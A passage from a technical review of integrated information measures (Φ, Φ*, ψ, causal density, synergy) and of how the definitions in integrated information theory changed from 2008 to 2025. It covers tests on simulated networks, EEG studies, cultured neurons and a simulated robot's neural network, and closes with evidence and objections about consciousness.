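| Mutual information of past and present | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Empirical Φ | 0.12 | −0.29 | −0.65 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.24 |
| Φ* | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Φ_G | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ψ | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

At c = 0.9, stochastic interaction exceeds the total information that the network carries from one step to the next. *Measuring Integrated Information* argues that a good measure should approach zero as c approaches 1, because the whole then consists of copies of its parts. Φ*, ψ and causal density behave this way.

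Φ_G fails it for a defensible reason. Both elements respond to the same sum, so any difference between them disappears at the next step. In the best model without connections between them, each element keeps about 0.6 of its own previous value, so part of the difference wrongly persists. Φ_G measures this error relative to the size of the difference, so it stays the same even when the difference is tiny. It measures how much the connections change the network's behaviour, while Φ* and ψ depend on how much the connections improve a prediction.

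### A network of 998 brain regions

Arsiwalla and Verschure (2016), in *The global dynamical complexity of the human brain network*, avoided the search for a minimum partition by always separating every node from every other. They used stochastic interaction with Gaussian noise:

⟨Φ⟩ = ½ log₂ [Π det Σ(Mᵏ₀|Mᵏ₁) / det Σ(X₀|X₁)]

Each part Mᵏ is a single node, so the numerator is a product of variances. A network of 1,000 nodes has about 10²⁹⁹ divisions into equal halves, but only one division into single nodes.

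They applied the formula to a map of the human cortex with 998 regions and about 28,000 connections, which other researchers had derived from brain scans that trace nerve fibres. They simulated the activity with a linear model in which a single setting controlled the overall strength of the connections. For comparison, they shuffled the connection strengths to create a randomly rewired network. The two networks had nearly the same value when the connections were weak, but the brain network's value rose above the random network's as the connections became stronger.

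Arsiwalla and Verschure argue that separating all nodes captures the complete information that a network integrates. But the resulting value can't show whether the network is one system, which is the main purpose of Φ. Two unconnected copies of the two-element network above, with c = 0, would together score 0.61 bits. The value is at best an upper limit on what a search for the weakest link would find.

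The comparison with the rewired network also has a problem. The value rises steeply as a network approaches the connection strength at which its activity becomes unstable. This limit is 1.49 for the brain network, but shuffling the connections can change it. At equal strength, the brain network may have scored higher because it was closer to its limit, not because its wiring integrates more in general. A fair test would put both networks equally close to their limits and use many rewired networks instead of one.

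### Hundreds of possible measures

The measures described so far are a small selection. Tegmark describes a network by a table of the probabilities that each state leads to each possible next state. If two parts do not affect each other, this table is the product of two smaller tables, one for each part. Every measure in Tegmark's scheme quantifies how badly such a product approximates the real table.

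Defining a measure requires choosing how to construct the smaller tables, which probability distributions to compare, what to treat as known about the starting state, and how to measure the distance between distributions. There are five options for the tables, twelve for the distributions and the starting state together, and seven for the distance, which gives 420 combinations. Tegmark reduces them to a handful by requiring a measure to have a few properties, such as never being negative and being zero for two parts that do not affect each other.

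Empirical Φ lacks both of these properties. It can be nonzero even when the parts don't influence each other, if their starting states are correlated, for the same reason that Epasto and Nardelli's theorem fails for uneven distributions. Measures that use uniform noise can become infinite for continuous variables. To fix this, Tegmark proposes "mild noising", which replaces a part's inputs with noise that follows the distribution observed in the rest of the network. Of the seven distances, only relative entropy gets the top rating for both ease of interpretation and practicality of computation.

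Some of the remaining choices depend on what one means by integration, so calculation can't settle them. If A affects B but B does not affect A, empirical Φ, stochastic interaction and Φ* can all be above zero. Some researchers think such a system should score zero, because A would behave the same without B. Tegmark lists scoring zero in this case as a minor property that only some authors consider important.

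### Eight-node networks

*Measuring Integrated Information* tests six measures on simulated networks of eight nodes with Gaussian noise. It considers only divisions into two equal halves and doesn't normalise, so that differences in the search for partitions don't affect the comparison. One test uses six types of wiring and scales every network to a spectral radius of 0.9. The spectral radius is the largest factor by which any pattern of activity carries over from one step to the next.

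| Measure | Ranking, highest first |
|---|---|
| Φ_G and ψ | one-way ring, weighted optimised, two-way ring, small-world, binary optimised, fully connected |
| Empirical Φ and Φ* | one-way ring, weighted optimised, binary optimised, small-world, two-way ring, fully connected |
| Stochastic interaction and causal density | weighted optimised, one-way ring, binary optimised, two-way ring, small-world, fully connected |

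Barrett and Seth's genetic algorithm produced the "optimised" networks, which have either variable (weighted) or equal (binary) connection strengths. The small-world network is a two-way ring with two long-range shortcuts.

All the measures rank the fully connected network last, and most rank the one-way ring first. The ring's top ranking is odd, since each node only passes on a weakened copy of its neighbour's value with some noise. Griffith raised much the same objection to state-based Φ with his network of copying elements. None of the measures closely follows structural complexity as network theorists usually define it.

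Barrett and Seth had found the opposite order for the two rings, with the two-way ring having twice the empirical Φ of the one-way ring. The two results are compatible because the scaling differs. Barrett and Seth gave every connection a strength of 0.25, whereas the other comparison gave both rings a spectral radius of 0.9. Each node in the two-way ring has two inputs, so at that radius its connections have a strength of only 0.45, compared with 0.9 in the one-way ring. The scaling also explains why the optimised networks did not have the highest empirical Φ in that comparison, since they do at a spectral radius of 0.5. Whether one kind of wiring integrates more than another therefore depends on what the comparison holds constant.

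The study also generated 50 random networks for each combination of connection density and noise correlation. Every measure except Φ_G was highest at an intermediate density. Φ*, ψ, Φ_G and causal density peaked at intermediate values of the average correlation between nodes. Stochastic interaction mostly rose with this correlation, and empirical Φ mostly fell.

*Measuring Integrated Information* recommends further work on ψ, Φ* and causal density, and describes empirical Φ as erratic. The recommendation assumes that a good measure should be high when a network combines coordination with independence. This is reasonable, but the tests assume it too, so they can't confirm it. The study covers only linear Gaussian networks and warns against treating any of these measures as an approximation of the Φ in integrated information theory.

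### Tests on people and neurons

A recording must be short enough for its statistics to stay constant but long enough to cover the states the brain can enter, and it is hard to be sure of both.

*On the Operational Utility of Measures of Multichannel EEGs* (2021) tests whether such measures can distinguish recordings made with eyes closed from those made with eyes open. The two conditions are easy to tell apart because most people develop a strong alpha rhythm, a wave of 8 to 13 cycles per second, when they close their eyes, and it usually disappears as soon as they open them. The study recorded ten EEG channels from thirteen healthy volunteers, excluded one as an outlier, and analysed about ten seconds for each condition.

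Neural complexity was higher with eyes closed than with eyes open. ψ was also higher with eyes closed when the model predicted each value from only the previous time step. But when the model used three to six past steps, as selected by a statistical criterion, ψ was higher with eyes open in the same recordings.

After the researchers filtered out the alpha rhythm, neural complexity no longer differed significantly between the conditions. One of the two versions of ψ also lost its significance, although the paper's results and discussion sections differ on which one. Lempel-Ziv complexity separated the conditions most clearly, but it measures how well a signal can be compressed and does not measure integration. The preprint, *On the Operational Utility of Measures of EEG Integrated Information* (2021), concludes that these results warrant caution about using the measures for consciousness.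 The published abstract omits this remark.

The volunteers were awake in both conditions, so the study can't show whether a measure tracks consciousness, but it does show how much the measures depend on the analysis. The paper also reviews earlier work that found higher neural complexity in generalised seizures, in severe brain damage from lack of oxygen, and in people with probable Alzheimer's disease. These findings count against the idea that neural complexity indicates a healthy, conscious brain, though they may also depend on the analysis. In one other eyes-open study, transforming the signals to a normal distribution reversed the direction of the difference.

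Results from anaesthesia and brain injury are mixed as well. In their 2018 overview, Arsiwalla and Verschure describe an experiment with Granger causality, which measures how much one signal's past helps to predict another and is the basis of causal density. As the anaesthetic propofol made people unconscious, Granger causality between the front and back of the cingulate cortex increased in both directions in most of them. A measure of the information shared between pairs of EEG channels did better. In a study with 181 recordings, it distinguished patients in a vegetative state from minimally conscious and fully conscious ones. But it doesn't compare a whole with its parts, so its success is not direct evidence for any version of Φ.

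Mayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, used 32 electrodes to stimulate neurons grown in a dish. A computer switched two hidden signals on and off, and these signals determined how likely each electrode was to deliver a pulse. Over 100 sessions, the neurons came to respond differently to the two signals. The team ran 27 such experiments on 12 cultures.

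Mayama and colleagues calculated Φ_R, a measure of synergy, for every pair of responsive recording sites in each session. They used these values as connection strengths in a graph and looked for groups of sites that were hard to cut apart. The value for the most integrated group rose early in training, then settled at a lower level that was still above its starting value.

They also estimated Bayesian surprise, which is how much the neurons updated their implicit "beliefs" about the hidden signals. Its average correlation with integration was 0.88. Integration had no significant correlation with variational free energy, which is lower the better a model balances accuracy and simplicity, so integration did not simply increase as the neurons' model improved.

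However, Bayesian surprise also had a correlation of 0.78 with how varied the neurons' responses were, and sites with more varied responses tended to belong to the more integrated groups. Mayama and colleagues suggest that this variety explains the link. If it does, a much simpler statistic might have tracked the training just as well. Their measure also uses only pairs of sites, so it can miss information that only three or more sites carry together. For example, if one of three sites fires whenever exactly one of the other two does, every pair can look independent.

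## Revised definitions of Φ since 2014

Tononi's group has changed almost every step of the 2008 calculation. The group counts the 2008 measure as part of version 2.0 of integrated information theory (IIT). It published IIT 3.0 in 2014 and IIT 4.0 in 2022 and 2023. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review, names 4.0 as the current version, although a 2025 paper had already revised one of that version's formulas. Because the calculations differ so much, the same Φ value means something different in each version.

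| Step | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements outside the group | Replaced by noise | Fixed in their actual states | Fixed for effects; weighted by their likely past states for causes |
| Repertoires | Causes | Causes and effects | Causes and effects |
| Comparison | Relative entropy | Earth mover's distance | Intrinsic difference |
| Cuts | Both directions | One direction, two parts | Inputs, outputs or both, for each part |
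| Divisor for choosing the partition | Based on the smallest part | None | Number of possible connections cut |
| Overlapping complexes | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

### The 2014 version

The 2008 algorithm starts from the whole group and compares it with its parts. The algorithm in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* starts with mechanisms, which are single elements and every combination of them, so a group of three elements has seven mechanisms. For each mechanism, it replaces the group's other elements with noise and calculates a cause repertoire over past states and an effect repertoire over next states.

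The algorithm then partitions the mechanism, measures how much each repertoire changes, and takes the lower result:

φ = min(φ_cause, φ_effect)

It repeats this for every set of elements the mechanism might constrain, and keeps the cause and the effect with the highest values. If φ is above zero, the mechanism and its cause and effect form a "concept". The paper's main example, a system of three gates (OR, AND and XOR), has six of seven possible concepts.

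Φ compares the set of all concepts, C, with the set that remains after a one-way cut through the group:

Φ = min D(C, C_cut), over all one-way cuts

D is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between states. The work increases with the number of elements that differ between the two states. For concepts, the algorithm moves φ instead of probability. If a cut destroys a concept, the algorithm moves that concept's φ to the "null" concept, which constrains nothing.

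In a system of two elements that copy each other, the state of each element fixes the previous and next state of the other, which would otherwise be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Turning one distribution into the other requires moving half of the probability by one element, so φ is 0.5 for each element. The two elements together form no concept, because splitting them loses nothing. Cutting the connection from the first element to the second removes the first element's effect and the second's cause, so both concepts disappear. Each concept lies at a distance of 1 from the null concept (0.5 for the cause and 0.5 for the effect). Φ is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, compared with 2 bits under the 2008 definition.

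One-way cuts also explain why feedforward networks have a Φ of zero from 2014 on. If signals only run from A to B, cutting the connections from B to A removes nothing, and the least damaging cut determines Φ. The element that fires only if eight others were firing had a Φ of 8 bits in 2008 and now has a Φ of zero. The paper compares such an element to an employee who transcribes a board's meetings but cannot give the board feedback, and so isn't an integral part of it.

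For the same reason, copies of the three AND gates can no longer be in the same complex as the gates. In addition, of any overlapping groups, only the one with the highest Φ now counts as a complex, so an element belongs to at most one complex.

### PyPhi and the search for shortcuts

Researchers usually calculate the newer versions of Φ with PyPhi, a Python program from Tononi's group. It needs a transition probability matrix, which lists the probability that each state of the network leads to each other state. A later extension accepts elements with more than two states, but this makes the calculation larger. A network of ten elements has 1,024 possible states if each element has two states, and 59,049 if each has three.

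According to Nilsen and colleagues, the computing time for the 2014 Φ grows as n × 53ⁿ for n binary elements. If run times followed this formula exactly, a calculation that took a hundredth of a second for six elements would take a day and a half for ten. They put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 elements, or 20 to 30 with special assumptions about the network.

To find out whether measures that take less computation could replace the 2014 Φ, they generated 2,032 random networks of three to six elements. Each element fired if its active excitatory inputs outnumbered its active inhibitory ones. They calculated the 2014 Φ for 61,224 states and compared it with several faster measures. Many of the faster measures give one value per network, so these were compared with the network's highest Φ in any state.

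| Shortcut | Correlation with Φ, state by state | Correlation with the network's highest Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off only single elements | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Assuming that cuts create no new concepts | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Treating the whole network as the complex | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| The 2008 Φ | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Number of reachable states | – | 0.83 |
| Φ* | – | 0.82 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | – | 0.72 |
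| Stochastic interaction | – | 0.54 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.31 |

The shortcuts in the first three rows simplify the exact calculation. They are accurate, but they still need the full transition matrix, and the computation still grows exponentially with the number of elements. They can therefore handle systems only a few elements larger than the full calculation can.

The number of reachable states, meaning states that at least one state leads to, measures state differentiation. The three AND gates have five reachable states out of eight. This measure did about as well as Φ*, but it also requires the transition matrix and doesn't measure integration. For example, two unconnected pairs of copying elements can reach all 16 of their states, although the whole system has a Φ of zero and each pair has a Φ of only 1.

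Many of the test networks had a highest Φ of exactly 0 or 1, and the value was usually 1 because the complex was a simple loop. When Nilsen and colleagues removed these networks, the correlation fell to 0.70 for both reachable states and Φ*, and to 0.62 for Lempel-Ziv complexity. Part of the apparent success therefore came from distinguishing loops from unintegrated networks. Low scores on most of the measures that take less computation indicated a low Φ, but networks with high scores varied widely in Φ. Nilsen and colleagues did not test liveliness.

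The fourth row also shows how much the definition changed. The 2008 and 2014 values have a correlation of 0.62, so results about particular states from one version do not carry over to the other. This would be a problem for anyone who uses the 2008 paper's examples as evidence for the theory today.

### The 2023 version

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, reversed the order of the calculation. The algorithm now finds the complexes first and looks at mechanisms inside them afterwards. It begins with intrinsic information, which concerns one specific next state s′ instead of a whole distribution:

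ii(s, s′) = p(s′|s) × log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)]

Here p(s′|s) is the probability that the current state s leads to s′, and p(s′) is the average of this probability over all possible current states. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of s′ above that average. The factor in front lowers the result if s could also lead to other states. The s′ with the highest value is the system's effect state, and a similar formula selects a cause state. The unit is the "ibit".

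The factor in front makes intrinsic information behave differently from relative entropy. An element whose next state is certain, but would otherwise be 0 or 1 with equal probability, gives 1 bit by either measure. If we add a second element that fires at random, relative entropy stays at 1 bit, but intrinsic information falls to 0.5 ibits because the probability is now spread over two states. Adding a third such element lowers it to 0.25 ibits.

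To measure integration, the algorithm cuts the system and replaces the lost signals with independent noise. For effects, the loss is

φ_e = p(s′|s) × log₂ [p(s′|s) / p_θ(s′|s)]

where p_θ is the probability after partition θ. Negative values count as zero. System integrated information, φ_s, is the lower of this and the corresponding loss for causes, across the minimum partition.

As in 2008, a divisor helps to choose that partition but is not applied to the final value. The divisor is now the number of connections that the partition could sever. For 100 elements, cutting all inputs to one element gives a divisor of 99, and a one-way cut between two halves gives 2,500. The divisor comes from *System Integrated Information*, which proves that it equals the highest φ_s any system could have across the partition. This gives it a clearer basis than the 2008 divisor, though the choice of partition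 can still be unstable.

The symbol Φ now refers to something else. Once the algorithm has found a complex, it calculates φ for each mechanism in it (now called a "distinction") and for each "relation", an overlap between the causes or effects of distinctions. Φ is the sum:

Φ = Σ φ_distinctions + Σ φ_relations

According to the theory, φ_s determines which elements form a complex, and Φ is the amount of its consciousness. The two can differ greatly. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes a ring of six slightly noisy copying elements with a φ_s of 1.74 and a Φ of only 7.65 ibits. Six elements with more varied connections have 27 distinctions, over 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452 ibits. Listing every relation can be infeasible, but a formula gives the sum of their φ from the distinctions alone.

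The same paper compares three circuits that each open a gate after eight coins. The circuits have three binary elements each and pass through equivalent sequences of states, but Φ is 21.01 ibits for one and 3.64 ibits for another. The third has only feedforward connections between some of its elements, so its φ_s is zero.

### Three AND gates, revisited

The three AND gates show how much the revisions can change a value. State 001 leads to 000, even if noise replaces all of C's signals, because A and B are both off and each needs the other to be on before it can fire. That cut loses nothing on the effect side, so φ_s is zero. It is also zero in state 000, for the same reason.

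In state 111, every gate needs both of its inputs to keep firing. Cutting each connection halves the probability that its target fires, a loss of 1 ibit. Every partition therefore has a normalised value of 1. The 2023 rule for such ties selects the partition with the highest φ_s before normalisation. That partition cuts all six connections, so the result is 6 ibits.

| State | Φ in 2008 (bits) | φ_s in 2023 (ibits) | φ_s in 2025 (ibits) |
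|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The state with the highest Φ under the 2008 definition has no Φ under the 2023 definition. The order of the gates by Φ is now closer to their order by liveliness, which also depends on effects and is highest in state 111.

The zeros in the last column come from Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, who require a system to have alternatives of its own. Suppose a perfectly reliable element copies its own state and is now at 1. An experimenter could set it to 0, but left to itself it will always be at 1. They argue that such an element cannot make a difference to itself, and they measure the missing alternatives by

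i_diff = −log₂ p(s′|s)

i_diff is zero if the next state is certain. Intrinsic information becomes the lower of i_diff and the 2023 quantity, and φ_s can't exceed that lower value. If a self-copying element keeps its state with probability p, φ_s is zero at p = 0.5, where the element's behaviour is random, and at p = 1. φ_s peaks at 0.427 ibits when p = 0.744.

As a result, every deterministic network now scores zero, including all three coin counters from the 2023 paper. With slight noise, scores stay close to zero. If each AND gate gives the wrong output 1% of the time, state 111 has a φ_s of 5.70 ibits by the 2023 formula and about 0.0004 by the new one, because the gates' previous state is still almost certain.

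This revision fits poorly with the 2023 paper, which cites the nearly deterministic behaviour of cortical neurons in favour of the cortex. Mayner and colleagues reply that larger units, such as groups of neurons, usually have more alternatives than their components. One reason they give is that many detailed patterns correspond to one state of the group, so the exact state of the components is uncertain. But then part of what the theory counts as a system's own alternatives depends on how coarsely we describe the system.

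The theory does restrict the choice of description. Since 2023, it has required a large unit to be more integrated than any system formed from a subset of its components. This rules out the two large copying units from the 2008 paper, because the components within each unit were not connected to each other. Among the permitted descriptions, the theory uses the one with the highest φ_s. Mayner and colleagues found that two unreliable AND gates have a higher φ_s as a single unit than as a pair when their error rate is above 9.6%, and a lower one below that.

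### Ties and the uniqueness of Φ

If Φ is the amount of consciousness in a system, it should have exactly one value for each state. Critics object that the definitions often allow several.

In the 2014 version, Φ can depend on which of several equally irreducible causes the algorithm picks. For example, if a single AND gate is firing, both of its inputs must have been firing. The algorithm has to find the gate's most irreducible cause, but the first input alone, the second alone and the two together all have a φ of 0.5. If a cut then destroys the gate's concept, the cause side of the concept has to move a distance of 0.5 if the algorithm picked one input as the cause, but 1 if it picked both.

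Krohn and Ostwald (2017), in *Computing integrated information*, rewrote the 2014 measure in general terms, deriving every step from a single joint probability distribution over a system's states at two consecutive time steps. In a worked example, they also found ties that allow Φ to take more than one value. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the Non-uniqueness Problem in Integrated Information Theory*, calculated every value of Φ that the definition allows for a given system. These values often included both zero and positive numbers, which would leave it undecided whether the system is conscious.

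If causes tie, Albantakis and colleagues choose the one that leads to the highest Φ, which usually favours larger sets. If overlapping groups tie for the highest φ_s, none of them is a complex, and the next best untied group is the complex instead. They consider any remaining ties harmless because the resulting structures would be identical from the system's own perspective.

These rules produce a single answer in most cases, but that doesn't make it the right one, and small changes can still overturn it. For the AND gates in state 111, choosing the lowest value among tied partitions, as in 2008, would give 2 ibits instead of 6. If one gate gives the wrong output 1% of the time while the other two stay perfect, the tie breaks in favour of cutting off that gate's inputs, and φ_s for the three gates drops from 6 to 1.94 ibits. The two reliable gates have 2 ibits by themselves, so they become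 the complex and the third gate drops out. A much smaller error rate would have the same effect.

The published paper itself lists the handling of ties and of elements outside the system among the choices that remain open.

Values can differ because of the choice of measure as well as because of ties. For two elements whose past is certain, relative entropy gives 2 bits, the earth mover's distance gives 1, and intrinsic difference gives 2 ibits. The theory's defenders reply that only intrinsic difference has three properties that they derive from the theory: it is zero only if a system makes no difference, it rises when a system grows without noise and falls when it grows without signal, and it concerns specific states. This settles the choice for people who accept all three properties, but it won't persuade anyone who sees no reason why adding a random element should reduce the information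 that the others carry.

The set of permitted partitions also affects Φ, though perhaps less. For some of their networks, Nilsen and colleagues repeated the 2014 calculation with partitions into any number of parts. The new values accounted for 92% of the variation in the old ones across states. This agreement is close enough for comparing groups of networks, but not for deciding whether a particular system has a Φ of zero.

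### Integration as synergy

Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, proposes replacing the comparison between intact and cut systems with synergy, the information that sources give only in combination. Synergy was also the basis of ψ. To calculate it, one finds the joint distribution that preserves each source's relation to the target but minimizes the total information the sources give about the target. Synergy is the amount by which the information in the real distribution exceeds this minimum. An XOR gate with random inputs has 1 bit of synergy, because neither input alone gives any information about the output.

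Griffith's measures apply this to the parts of a system in the past or future, with the whole present state as the target. The table compares one of them with the official versions for pairs of elements. Each gate takes input from both elements, including itself. The values are averages over states, and from 2014 on they cover only causes, so they can differ from the full values. (The full 2014 Φ of the copying pair, for instance, is 1.)

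| Pair of elements | 2008 | 2014 | 2023 | 2025 | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One copies the other, which is always silent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two AND gates | 0.19 | 1.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| AND gate and XOR gate | 1.19 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Two XOR gates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

In every official version before 2025, the copying pair has the highest value in the table, so Griffith's earlier objection to copying networks still applies. If two hemispheres did nothing but copy their states back and forth, he would not attribute a single experience to them. He also objected earlier to values that exceed the total information available, and some still do. For example, the two XOR gates have only 0.5 ibits of intrinsic information in total, but their 2023 value is 1. The cap introduced in 2025 removes this excess, but Griffith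 sees no theoretical reason why deterministic systems could not be conscious.

The objection to copying is weaker against the 2023 theory as a whole than against φ_s. Copying rings have a fairly high φ_s, but the theory now uses Φ as the amount of consciousness, and the six-element ring has a much lower Φ than the more varied network of the same size.

Synergy also has problems. The version closest to IIT 4.0 takes the lower of the synergies with the past and the future. It was zero for every pair Griffith tried, so his comparison covers only causes. When only causes are considered, some feedforward networks again score above zero, which he finds acceptable.

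He therefore proposes three alternatives that treat past and future together. The most permissive counts any information about the present that no single part supplies, whether in the past or the future. Another joins each part's past to its own future, so that only combinations of different parts count. The strictest counts only information that requires the past and future of every part. Like the 2025 φ_s, it is zero for deterministic systems. The most permissive and the strictest use at least four sources even for a system with two parts, but efficient methods for calculating synergy exist only for two or three sources.

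## What the measures show about consciousness

Researchers can use a measure of integration to argue that integration accompanies consciousness, that consciousness requires it, or that the two are the same thing. Each claim needs different evidence and sets different requirements for the algorithm that computes the measure.

### Correlate, condition or identity

Gamez deliberately considers only the weakest claim, that the measures correlate with consciousness. He defines a correlate of an experience as a minimal set of structures in the brain that is present when the experience is present and absent when it is absent. Researchers look for correlates by comparing what people report with measurements of their brains. An algorithm's output only has to rise and fall with consciousness, so its units don't matter and a rough substitute for Φ will do if it is reliable.

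Aaronson rejects integrated information theory but allows that a large Φ may be one necessary condition for consciousness among many. A conscious system with low integration would refute this claim, so a method used to test it must not give low values by mistake. Liveliness does not meet this requirement, since it is zero for some networks with a Φ above zero. A method that overestimates integration can instead hide a real counterexample.

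Tononi makes the strongest claim, that an experience is identical to the set of all concepts that a complex specifies and that Φ is the amount of that experience. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) presents this claim as part of the 2014 version of the theory. An identity can't be approximate, so it requires one value of Φ, one boundary around the conscious elements and one correct level of description. The ties that make Φ non-unique are therefore a much more serious problem for this claim than for the claim that Φ correlates with consciousness.

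The claim that consciousness is information integration also rules out a threshold for consciousness. Gamez points out that a brain in deep sleep and a stone both integrate some information. If the claim is true, both must be slightly conscious. Someone who claims only that consciousness and integration are correlated can say that consciousness starts above a certain level of integration.

### Predictions for a robot's neural network

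Using Φ to predict consciousness in a particular system requires deciding which elements count as conscious, and when. *Information integration based predictions about the conscious states* (Gamez, 2010) does this for a simulated network of about 18,000 spiking neurons that moves the eye of a virtual robot. *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (Gamez, 2008) gives the details.

The network learns which eye movements bring red or blue objects into view. When a blue object appears, a layer called Inhibition cuts the network off from its visual input and motor output. The network then runs through possible eye movements internally until one produces the activity that is associated with a red object. This activates a layer called Emotion, which reconnects the network to the eye.

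Gamez used Tononi and Sporns's 2003 measure, not state-based Φ. He estimated that a full search of the 17,544 neurons would take about 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ years on his two ordinary desktop computers, so his program instead grew each group from a single neuron. It added a connected neuron, removed it if Φ fell, and continued until no connected neuron raised Φ. He also limited the number of bipartitions the program examined at each size and the number of neurons a group could contain.

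The group with the highest Φ that came out of this had 91 neurons and a Φ of 103. It contained all 25 neurons of Inhibition, most of Emotion and a few from other layers. Gamez took it as the main complex and counted a neuron as conscious whenever it belonged to this group and was firing. (Separate complexes with at least half its Φ would have counted too, but he found none that didn't overlap with it.)

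Gamez then recorded the network for about 900 time steps while it avoided a blue cube. The only neurons in the main complex that fired were in Emotion and Inhibition. He had separately tested which neurons carry information about what the eye sees or how it moves, and the ones that fired carried no such information. The prediction was therefore that the network was conscious without being conscious of anything.

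For comparison, Gamez derived predictions from two other theories. Aleksander's theory requires neurons that combine sensory information with information about the body's movements. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory requires, among other things, a coherent model of the world and a sense of the present, which Gamez translated into high Φ and feedback connections.

| Theory | What Gamez measured | Layers predicted to be conscious during the recording |
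|---|---|---|
| Tononi | Membership of the main complex | Emotion and Inhibition |
| Aleksander | Information shared with both vision and movement | The two layers that link vision to movement |
| Metzinger | Highest Φ of any complex containing the neuron, if it includes feedback | Almost all active neurons |

The predictions for Tononi's and Aleksander's theories share no neurons. Nothing could show which is right, because the network can't report an experience, and few people would believe it if it could.

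The prediction from Φ also depends heavily on the method. The main complex had a Φ of 103, but many other complexes overlapped with it and had nearly the same Φ, some as high as 102. Gamez calls it somewhat arbitrary to pick out just one. Some groups reached 129 while they were still growing, but the program discarded them when they exceeded the size limit, so the true main complex could be a larger group that the search never completed. However, checking only some of the bipartitions usually makes Φ too high, because the program can miss the weakest one, and this error is greater in larger groups.

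Gamez tested the growing method on Tononi and Sporns's networks of eight elements. The method identified the group with the highest Φ every time, but it also produced several false complexes, probably because the order in which it added elements affected the result. The scaling of connection strengths also affects the results. Tononi and Sporns rescale the inputs of every element to the same total, which can turn a connection of 0.00001 into one of 0.5. Gamez multiplied all strengths by a single factor to avoid this.

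Counting only firing neurons is open to dispute. Tononi and Koch hold that silent neurons contribute to an experience as much as active ones, because their silence also restricts the possible past and future states. By that standard, all 91 neurons, including those that carry visual information, would have counted at every step, and the network might have been conscious of something.

Gamez concludes that a Φ of 103 has no absolute meaning until someone has calculated Φ for a waking human brain.

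### Evidence from people

The most impressive human evidence comes from the brain's response to magnetic pulses, which is complex when people are awake and much simpler when they are in deep sleep. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures this complexity by how hard the EEG response is to compress. Tononi and Koch report that PCI fell clearly in deep sleep, under several anaesthetics and in brain-damaged patients who had lost consciousness. It was high in every conscious person tested up to 2015, including conscious patients.

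Like Φ, PCI relies on an intervention, but it uses a pulse to one area instead of every possible state, and it doesn't compare the whole with its parts. A chain of brain areas without feedback could in principle turn a pulse into a complicated pattern and score high on PCI, even though its Φ is zero under the definition used since 2014. PCI is good evidence that consciousness goes along with widespread and varied interactions in the cortex, which many theories would predict.

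Balduzzi (2011), in *Estimating integrated information with TMS pulses during wakefulness, sleep and under anesthesia*, tries to relate TMS pulses to a measure of integration. In sleep and under anaesthesia, neurons switch between firing and silence, which he finds greatly reduces the brain's ability to integrate information. This is one reason PCI and Φ might fall together in sleep, but the paper does not give a value of Φ for any brain.

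An anaesthesia experiment by Lee and colleagues came closer. As Gamez describes it, they recorded EEG from eight sites, calculated how the signals varied together, and fed the results into the 2003 algorithm. Integration in the gamma band (fast brain waves) was higher when people were conscious. However, the algorithm is meant for imposed states, not recorded activity. Each electrode also picks up a very large number of neurons, so the elements measured were very different from those in the theory.

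Another difficulty is that researchers tend to find support for the theory they set out to test. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues) cites a study showing that an experiment's methods predict which theory it will support, regardless of its results. In an adversarial test, supporters of rival theories agree on the methods and predictions in advance.

The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published such a test in 2025. The test compared integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. The consortium showed pictures to 256 people for different lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Activity in parts of the back of the cortex lasted about as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory had predicted.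 But the theory had also predicted that areas there would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, and they did not. The workspace theory did no better, because the burst of activity it predicted when a picture disappeared was mostly missing.

The consortium did not calculate Φ either. The predictions followed from a further assumption, that the main complex lies towards the back of the cortex, and from the expectation that its parts would fire in synchrony. A supporter can give up either of these and keep the formula for Φ.

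In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo invents a rival theory to show how little the older facts about the cerebellum and the split brain prove. In this theory, consciousness is Omicron, the amount of information that circulates in feedback loops. A brain without a corpus callosum still has loops in each hemisphere, so it should have two consciousnesses. The cerebellum lacks connections between its modules, so it should have none. Cerullo doesn't believe this theory, but it accounts for both facts as well as Φ does.

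Tononi and Koch do make predictions that are harder to derive from other theories. They expect that if the signals between the brain's hemispheres gradually weakened, a minimal change would at some point split one experience into two. They also predict that a person could be conscious while the neurons in the cortex were almost silent, but that the same neurons would contribute nothing to consciousness if a drug made them unable to fire.

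### Networks that behave alike

The prediction about silent neurons is hard to test by asking people what they experience. Suppose a drug disables only neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. The rest of the brain receives the same signals, so the person says and does the same things even though, according to the theory, their experience has changed.

Doerig and colleagues made this a general objection in 2019 with the unfolding argument. Researchers ultimately learn whether someone is conscious from reports or other behaviour. But a network with a high Φ has a feedforward counterpart with the same behaviour and a Φ of zero, as in the proof by He, Wu and colleagues. The networks' behaviour is equally good evidence of consciousness in each, so no experiment that relies on it could confirm that only one of them is conscious.

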